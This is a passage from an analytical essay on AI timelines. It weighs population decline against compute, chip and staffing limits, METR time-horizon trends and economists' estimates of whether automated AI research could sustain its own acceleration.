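We can use Jones's model to test the earlier objection that better institutions could make up for a much smaller population. A population that shrinks by 1% a year takes 230 years to fall to a tenth of its size. To offset this, institutions would have to make each person 1% more productive at research every year throughout. Technology would then reach about 2.2 times today's level, compared with about 1.7 times if institutions stayed the same. By then, technology would be growing by only 0.13% a year.

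A single reform does much less. If better institutions doubled everyone's research output when population peaked, and then improved no further, the ceiling would rise from 1.7 to about 2.1 times today's level.

Better education has the same weakness. Jones finds that for more capable people to substitute for more people, their ability would have to grow exponentially without end. Every child starts from nothing and spends perhaps 16 years in school, so each generation would have to gain more ability in those years than the last one did. He finds no evidence that this happens.

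Training more of the world's potential researchers offers a larger gain, since the research workforce might grow four- or fivefold. If it did so just as population began to fall, the ceiling would rise to 2.6 or 2.7 times today's level, equal to another 31 to 37 years of progress at the current rate. These figures are optimistic, because training so many people would take decades. Hanson's estimate already includes some of the gain, because he assumes another 30 years of normal economic growth, and poor countries becoming richer is part of that growth.

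These objections weaken the forecast but don't refute it. Institutions and talent could delay the fading of progress by several decades, which would be very valuable if AI were nearly ready. But neither can grow forever to offset a population that keeps shrinking.

### Whether AI will arrive first

When Hanson wrote about the pause, he called human-level AI an "off chance". He thought developing it in time would be quite a challenge, and that policies to slow AI would make it harder still. Inventors would have to work out the basic ideas, then many practical details, and then ways to make the machines cheap. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he already thought in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small steps, so a sudden leap to human-level AI was unlikely.

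Expectations have changed a great deal since then. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how people in the field became more pessimistic and then abruptly changed their minds. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and said they needed another decade. Wiblin had almost finished researching the reasons for the pessimism when the mood reversed.

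These swings matter less for Hanson's question than they seem to. Even Karpathy's pessimistic forecast of a decade points to 2035, twenty years before the earliest population peak above. The pause would come first only if forecasts like his were wrong by decades. AI forecasts have been that wrong before, but systems that often failed at basic arithmetic in 2022 can now find software security flaws that experts have missed. The odds that transformative AI will arrive before population falls look much better than they did when Hanson wrote.

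Hanson has not published a new date for human-level AI. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a post from around the middle of 2026, he argues against a pause in AI development and describes AI systems as humanity's descendants, who will inherit its values and should be free to differ from it. Readers took this to mean that he now expects human-level AI much sooner, but he replied that he had said nothing about timescales. If he still expects it to take a century, a pause in innovation remains his default forecast. If not, he may now think that machines, rather than the Amish, will inherit the world.

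AI could also prevent Jones's ceiling without matching people at everything. Suppose it makes each researcher m% more productive every year, on top of the gains from the tools they have always had. If population falls by 1% a year, total research effort grows by (m − 1)% a year, and technology has no ceiling as long as m is at least 1. To keep technology growing at 1.3% a year with β at 3, m would have to be 4.9, which would double each researcher's output every 14 years.

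These gains would have to continue. AI that tripled everyone's research output and then stopped improving would raise the ceiling only to 2.3 times today's level. At the end of the webinar, Benjamin Jones said he expected machines to take over research one task at a time, with each step giving the remaining people more leverage. He thought this might be enough to escape the Empty Planet even if nobody ever built a machine that could fully replace a researcher.

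## AI researchers before chips and talent run short: the 2028–2032 window

Hanson and Charles Jones think AI has several decades to arrive, because population shrinks slowly. Benjamin Todd thinks AI companies have less time, because he expects growth in their chips and staff to slow between 2028 and 2032. In the October 2026 version of his article for 80,000 Hours, he adds that AI must take over some of the research by then and earn enough to pay for each new round of training.

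### Chips, electricity and staff

Companies have more than quadrupled the computing power they use to train leading AI models each year. They did this by spending more, buying better chips, and taking over factory capacity that used to serve other customers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently its most advanced production lines mostly made chips for mobile phones. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. If their share doubled again, they would fill those lines, and output could then grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories.

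Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, makes the kind they need. Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, which he rounds to 50% growth. The 20% figure is an informed guess, based on remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel and a similar estimate from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

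Electricity could also run short. At current sales, AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would raise that to 40% or more. The United States could build the power plants, but regulation or a shortage of skilled workers might delay them.

OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would employ 300,000 people by 2033, one for every thirty researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. These totals include many people who sell or support products, and Todd admits it is hard to say who is advancing the technology. He expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly in the early 2030s.

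*AI in 2030*, a study Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is more optimistic about this decade. It projects that training compute, the computing power used to train a model, will keep growing by a factor of 4–5 each year, so the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. The computing clusters would cost about $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. The most credible reasons for a break in the trend, according to the study, are investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

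However, Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow only 2.3 times a year. Training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while because a single training run uses only about 2.5% of it. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, that share nearly doubles every year and would reach 100% in about five and a half years. But no company owns all the chips. If the largest run could use at most a quarter of them, it would reach that limit in about three and a half years, or early 2029 counting from 2025. Epoch AI's figures therefore imply a slowdown at about the time Todd expects one.

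### How much longer the same progress would take

Better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Training compute is growing 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute is growing 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. The table shows how long a 144-fold gain would take if growth slowed.

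| Compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to gain 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 2 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 3.3 |
| 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.7× | 5.0 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 6.1 |
| 1.5× | 1.36× | 2.04× | 7.0 |

Todd estimates that two years of progress would take 3–5 years if chips became scarce, and 5–7 years if the growth of the research workforce also slowed dramatically. The arithmetic supports both ranges. The low end of the first range assumes that algorithms keep improving at nearly their old speed, which seems unlikely because researchers need computing power to test new ones. The high end allows for algorithms improving by a factor of only 1.8 a year.

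These figures describe a slowdown, not a halt. Even in the slowest case, effective compute doubles in about a year.

### How time horizons work

Effective compute measures what companies put into AI rather than what AI can do. To estimate when AI will reach the threshold, many forecasters use the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

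One of the method's main developers warns in a note for METR (2026) that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI system can replace, not how long the system can work alone. The system may finish the work far sooner than a person would. He also thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

GPT-4 could complete tasks that take people a few minutes with a 50% success rate, while the best models of September 2026 can complete tasks that take people more than 16 hours at the same rate. At an 80% success rate, these models can only complete tasks of about three hours. If we take the 50% figure to be exactly 16 hours and draw the usual S-shaped curve through both points, they reach 98% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes. This extrapolation is rough, but it helps explain why a system that can often do two days of a programmer's work has not replaced programmers.

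METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. A model that solves nearly everything in the set leaves too few failures to show where its success curve crosses 50%. If we relied on just five tasks of about 16 hours each, and the curve had the same shape, solving two would give a horizon of about 10 hours and solving three about 26. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but METR has struggled to make them quickly enough because somebody has to design each one and people have to spend days or weeks completing it.

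Time horizons doubled about every seven months before 2024 and have doubled about every four months since. Todd projects that if the faster trend continues, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. He thinks a system that can do month-long tasks may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and companies could run millions of copies.

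Toby Ord objects that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to human-level AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he makes the same point about benchmarks in general, saying that AI keeps going from poor scores to nearly perfect ones, but that there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten more.

This uncertainty matters less while progress is fast. If the right threshold is ten-month tasks instead of one-month tasks, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the current pace. If each doubling took 14 months, the same mistake would make the forecast wrong by nearly four years.

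### Slower compute, slower horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that if compute grew more slowly, AI time horizons would grow proportionally more slowly too. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they add human researchers to the model and slow only compute growth, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

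They checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship held reasonably well over four orders of magnitude. But it flattened slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

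Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaching 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays would be even longer.

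The forecast starts from the slower trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. To compare this with a four-month doubling time, we can start both trends from a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability in September 2026. If compute growth falls from 4 times a year to 1.5 times at the end of 2028, then by the same rule of proportion, the four-month doubling time becomes nearly 14 months and the seven-month doubling time becomes 24.

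| Doubling time until the end of 2028 | Month-long tasks, no slowdown | Month-long tasks, with slowdown | Year-long tasks, no slowdown | Year-long tasks, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | End of 2031 |
| 7 months | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 | 2040 |

At the faster pace, AI can do month-long tasks before chips run short. At the slower pace, it can't do them until after the window, and it can't do year-long tasks until 2040. Measurements over the next two years are therefore very important, but METR can't make them reliably with its present tasks.

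The recent acceleration is evidence against strict proportionality. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 although compute costs rose no faster than before. Companies had found a new method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards an AI for solving them correctly. If researchers keep finding such methods, progress depends less on compute than the proportional model implies.

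*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by another writer, suggests that this was a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning began with a tiny share of training compute, so companies could expand it very quickly until it caught up with *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the acceleration then stops, it will have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Todd reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so it can grow only as fast as total training compute does.

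Whitfill and colleagues' model also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Two researchers at METR have since reviewed the bottlenecks that might prevent this, including data, compute and experiments, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

### Ord's forecast of slowing from 2027

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. He thought companies could still scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. By Todd's figures, companies have already made the first tenfold increase.

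Ord's main concern is that each further gain needs a much larger increase in compute. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he finds from OpenAI's data that letting a model reason 100 times longer improves its performance about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford to expand reinforcement learning that much only because they started with very little of it. Future gains would mostly have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

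In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Effective compute grows that much in about five and a half years if it multiplies by 12 each year, and in 17 years if it multiplies by 2.25.

A small fall in a model's error can still go with a large rise in what it can do. In the data from Whitfill and colleagues, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If that trend holds, a millionfold increase would make it about 500 times as long, turning a three-hour horizon into nine months of full-time work. The comparison is only a loose one, because the error and time-horizon figures come from different models.

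*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reader's reply to Ord, argues that progress would stay fast even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. With algorithms improving 3× a year and hardware 1.4×, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old rate without the usual growth in staff and experiments. If they improved only 1.5× a year, tenfold growth in effective compute would take 3.1 years.

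It is less clear whether AI can improve at work that nobody can check quickly. Wiblin reports Ord's example of an AI that might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned, by trial and error, to run a profitable one. In research, testing code can take seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take years.

Mathematics fits this distinction well. In 2025, Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task that larger models were not yet much better at. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming that its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached the top of the scale by September 2026. Forecasters have underestimated AI on problems with checkable answers, but we can't infer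 from this how quickly it will improve at choosing research directions.

### Why the forecasts differ by decades

According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects an automated coder around 2027–2030 and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later, between 2028 and 2033. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

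The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Combining that figure with the experts' median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an unconditional median would fall after 2050.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. An automated coder needs to do only one part of AI research, while the institute's definition requires AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. One occupation that is hard to automate could delay that date by years. But the AI Futures Project's later milestone is about as demanding, since it allows a few exceptions and requires AI to beat experts. Its dates are still 14 to 22 years earlier than those medians, so most of that gap must reflect a real disagreement about AI.

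Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives further evidence that the disagreement is real. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different even though they were answering the same question. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts overlap widely, although their medians are eight years apart. Kokotajlo forecasts AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. He considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. Ord forecasts *transformative AI*, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.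 His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years after the forecast. On either forecast, the AI could arrive before the supply of chips tightens or long after.

### Whether the chance falls after 2030

Todd claims that if AI has not begun to contribute to research by 2028–2032, the chance of this happening in any given year will fall substantially. He describes three scenarios, assuming no major pause in development:

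- Fast, 40%: AI has transformative effects within the next few years.
- Medium, 30%: progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI gets there before 2036.
- Others, 30%: these include a long path in which AI automates well-defined tasks but people still have to do the rest of the research, perhaps for decades.

He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

His probabilities imply a smaller fall in the annual chance than his argument suggests, at least at first. If the fast scenario runs until the end of 2029, a 40% chance over three and a quarter years is about 15% a year. If it doesn't happen, the medium scenario has a 50% chance, since it accounts for half of the remaining 60%. Spread over six years, that is about 11% a year. Ending the fast scenario a year earlier makes the fall steeper, from 20% to 9%. In either case, the annual chance remains substantial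 in the early 2030s.

Whether the yearly chance of reaching the threshold falls also depends on how near the threshold is. Suppose AI needs up to a million times as much effective compute, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the chance of reaching the threshold in a given year, if it hasn't been reached already, is 18% in the first year and 28% in the third. If growth then slows to 2.25-fold a year, the chance falls to 13% in the fourth.

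If AI needs at most 10,000 times as much, the chance that it arrives is 27% in the first year, 59% in the third, and 46% in the fourth, after the slowdown. The fourth-year chance is still much higher than the first because three years of failure have ruled out most of the possibilities. People who are confident that the threshold is close should therefore expect AI soon after 2030 if it has not arrived by then.

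Todd's inference is weaker if AI needs a new idea more than it needs larger models. The chance of finding an idea each year depends on how many researchers are looking and how many experiments they can run, not just on how fast those numbers are growing. If growth stopped in 2030, companies would still have far more chips and staff each year than they have now. Todd estimates that fundamental advances, such as deep learning, come about once a decade. A large, steady research effort could find another in the 2030s, although the fishing-out effect would probably make it harder to find than the last one.

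The slowdown might not last if AI earned enough to remove the bottlenecks. Todd puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion. It grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in just over four years. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years, so its customers could pay for far more factories. They could also pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI.

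However, factories, power plants and lithography machines take time to build, so higher revenue would be more likely to shorten a slowdown than to prevent it. Todd himself also thinks a system earning $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI, so the extra money would be greatest when AI needed it least. If AI stayed poor at long, ill-defined projects, customers would eventually run out of tasks to give it and revenue would stop growing. Cheaper open models would catch up, profits would shrink, and companies would struggle to pay for the next round of training just as chips became harder to get.

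## Automated AI research that sustains its own acceleration

Slower growth in chips and staff would matter much less if AI systems could do AI research themselves. A company could then get more researchers by improving its software, without hiring anyone or buying another chip. With research fully automated, progress would speed up only if the returns to research effort, r, were above 1, and could otherwise fade. Economists have estimated r from past AI progress, and most of their central estimates are above 1. But the data are poor, and r alone does not determine how fast progress would accelerate.

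### The loop and its first workforce

Suppose an AI system can do everything an AI researcher does. The company that owns it runs many copies on its chips, and the copies look for better algorithms. When they find one, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, which then look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put better software to work almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of construction and manufacturing.

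The first automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers that leading AI companies employ.

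This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI could use to run models, though the company could not easily spare most of it while serving paying customers. But even 1% of the central figure would be 200,000 researchers.

### Estimating r from past progress

When research effort grows steadily, technology grows r times as fast, so dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and their estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

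In a simple example of the calculation, Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The result is sensitive to how one counts staff. Using OpenAI's total headcount, which grew tenfold over four years (a continuous rate of 0.58), would raise r to 1.6.

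Other researchers have studied particular fields of AI. Ege Erdil and colleagues looked at computer chess, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden at computer vision, in which software recognises what is in an image. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for three subfields, including vision and language models.

| Field | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
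| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71, so language models are the only subfield of the three whose entire interval is above 1. They are also the most relevant subfield, since the systems now doing AI research are built on them.

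The most worrying source of error is that computing power grew very quickly over the same years. Some software improvements help mainly when training uses a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is much better than older designs at large scale but only slightly better at small scale. Part of the measured progress in software therefore depended on companies buying more chips, whereas in a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays fixed. For this reason, Chan and colleagues think this error would make estimates of r too high.

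The error could be large. In one of the studies Tadepalli draws on, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Counting only that factor would put software growth at 9% a year and r at about 0.1. These estimates are too low, because a company that already has a huge stock of chips can still make new discoveries that work at that scale. But the company would lose the extra benefit that older discoveries gained each time the scale increased.

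Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been important recently. They also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, though the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to use one. Prices suggest that using a model has become cheaper very quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of better chips. No estimate of r yet combines efficiency in training with efficiency in use.

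### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

Two fields with the same r can accelerate at very different speeds. With fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of software, g, changes according to:

g′ = (λ − β) · g²

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Starting from a growth rate g0, the time until progress is ten times as fast is:

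t = 0.9 / (g0 · (λ − β))

This formula depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio, λ/β. Halving both therefore doubles the time but leaves r unchanged. The table shows results for several sets of values, including those Chan and colleagues use.

| λ | β | r | Software growth at the start | Years until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
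| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 3× a year | 4.9 | 1,000,000× |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 3× a year | 1.7 | 130× |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 6.3× a year | 1.2 | 370× |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 6.3× a year | 1.7 | 3,900× |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 6.3× a year | 3.5 | 15,000,000× |

The third row uses values from the supplement by Chan and colleagues, who averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields. They assumed that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take 17 months, by which time a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The formula gives 15 months because it includes acceleration during the first doubling as well.

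A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and both Ord and Tadepalli do so in their work on AI. With the same r, reducing λ to 1 extends the time to about 1.7 years, and reducing it to 0.5 extends the time to three and a half years.

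The required efficiency gain, shown in the last column, may be a bigger problem when r is low. If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, software has to become a million times more efficient before progress is ten times as fast as today. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If only a thousandfold improvement remained, an r of 1.2 would never make progress much more than three times as fast, while an r of 1.9 would make it more than ten times as fast.

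Chan and colleagues may also have been too cautious about the starting point. They assume that fully automated research begins at today's pace, but they also estimate that the AI workforce would be at least several hundred times the number of human researchers. Even with a λ of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 32 times as fast, before any gains from the feedback loop. They implicitly assume that other obstacles would cancel this initial jump.

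These differences matter because Todd expects a slowdown between 2028 and 2032. If AI fully automated AI research at the start of 2029, progress could be ten times as fast by mid-2030 on Chan and colleagues' figures, but not until the end of 2033 with an r of 1.2 and slower initial growth. In the second case, companies might first have to get through several years of scarce chips.

### Acceleration while people still do some of the work

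Companies will probably automate research gradually, so the feedback could become self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. Cunningham (2026) shows in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most terms for such acceleration appear in only one publication. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he and eight other economists call it "self-sustaining acceleration" and, like Tadepalli, use the term for feedback that needs no extra chips or staff.

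They break the feedback into separate effects, such as how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and combine these to find its overall strength. The idea production function shows how strong it has to be. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software raises total research effort by e%. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if:

e · r > 1

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, e is 1, so the condition is that r is above 1. With partial automation, e is usually smaller. If r is 1.39, e has to be above 0.72. For a company whose software improves threefold a year, AI then has to multiply the company's total research effort by 2.2 every year, in addition to any growth from hiring.

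Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, say in their note for METR that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part. They call their calibration "very loose" and consider it a first draft. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, report that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably getting close. The calibration is too rough to show whether the threshold is one year away or many.

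Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per chip on those tasks. Each has its own returns to research effort, and acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves quickly, the same number of artificial researchers have to cover more and more tasks.

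Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the growth in time horizons that comes from better algorithms, which is about 46% of the total, and leaves out the rest, which comes from more computing power. This gives returns for capability of 3.45, far above the threshold.

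METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and they may not resemble the work of a research laboratory, where a project can take months. This is a limited problem because even at the low end of his range, where each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, the returns for capability are still about 1.4. A more serious problem is that for some tasks, length is a poor guide to difficulty. An experienced researcher may need an hour to reject a bad research direction, but a model that can complete two-day programming tasks may still be worse at this.

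Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, with returns of 1.07. Lowering them by about 6% would prevent self-sustaining acceleration in the model. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover that evidence, which comes from past AI development.

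The simulations are more useful for finding out which measurements matter. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

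The model probably understates the effect of AI that becomes better than any person at research, because Tadepalli treats an AI with superhuman judgement about research directions as equivalent to a cheaper AI with ordinary judgement. He criticises the standard model for making the same assumption about research as a whole, though it is more reasonable for a single task.

### Adding chips to the loop

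So far the stock of chips has been fixed. AI could also help to design better chips and to build more of them, and each would create another feedback loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself:

- Better software: about 50%.
- Better chip technology: about 65%.
- More chip production: about 80%.

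These odds are judgements, not model outputs, but their order makes sense. The historical record suggests r is about 5 for chips, much higher than most estimates for software, though extra labour without extra equipment would achieve less. Production has the best odds because a second factory can make as many chips as the first without any new ideas. However, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. A new factory takes years to build, so an explosion driven by chips would at first look more like an industrial boom.

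*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model of the economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

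An infinite growth rate only shows that the model no longer describes the world, but reaching one takes strikingly little automation. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the same model, reports that automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That figure depends heavily on how the model combines tasks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas form, in which a very large amount of work on one task can always make up for too little on another.

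The alternative is to treat tasks as weak links. Suppose AI can do 13% of research tasks and the number of artificial researchers rises a millionfold. In the Cobb-Douglas form, research output rises sixfold and would keep rising if more artificial researchers were added. With the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, output cannot exceed 1.4 times what people would produce alone, however many artificial researchers there are.

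Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links are important, but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli gives the same answer. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which AI research tasks will be automated last.

### Computing power for experiments

Automated AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million such researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Tadepalli's model omits this problem, and the one attempt to measure it produced two opposite results.

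Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power limits progress even when researchers are added. Acceleration could then continue only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have started an intelligence explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

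One dataset covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, computing power is a good substitute for researchers. On this measure, the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, high enough that automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

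Counting experiments instead of raw computing power reversed the result. As leading models get larger, experiments near their size take more computing power, so the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The elasticity on this measure is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

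The second result is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run. It also makes their measure of research computing per employee equal to training computing divided by three times the number of employees, so including training computing in the equation automatically explains most of the pattern. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

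The worry that computing power will limit research is still reasonable, and better algorithms don't remove it. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they also improve the leading models that the experiments are supposed to inform, so the number of experiments a company can run at that scale stays the same. Researchers can get around this by learning from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed improvement like this speeds up research only once. To keep computing power from limiting research, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones.

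Companies already use small models, to some extent, to predict how larger ones will perform. Performance changes with size in regular patterns, which researchers use to plan large training runs. However, some ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones. The computing power needed for useful experiments may therefore still grow as the leading models do, but more slowly. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to say how much more slowly.

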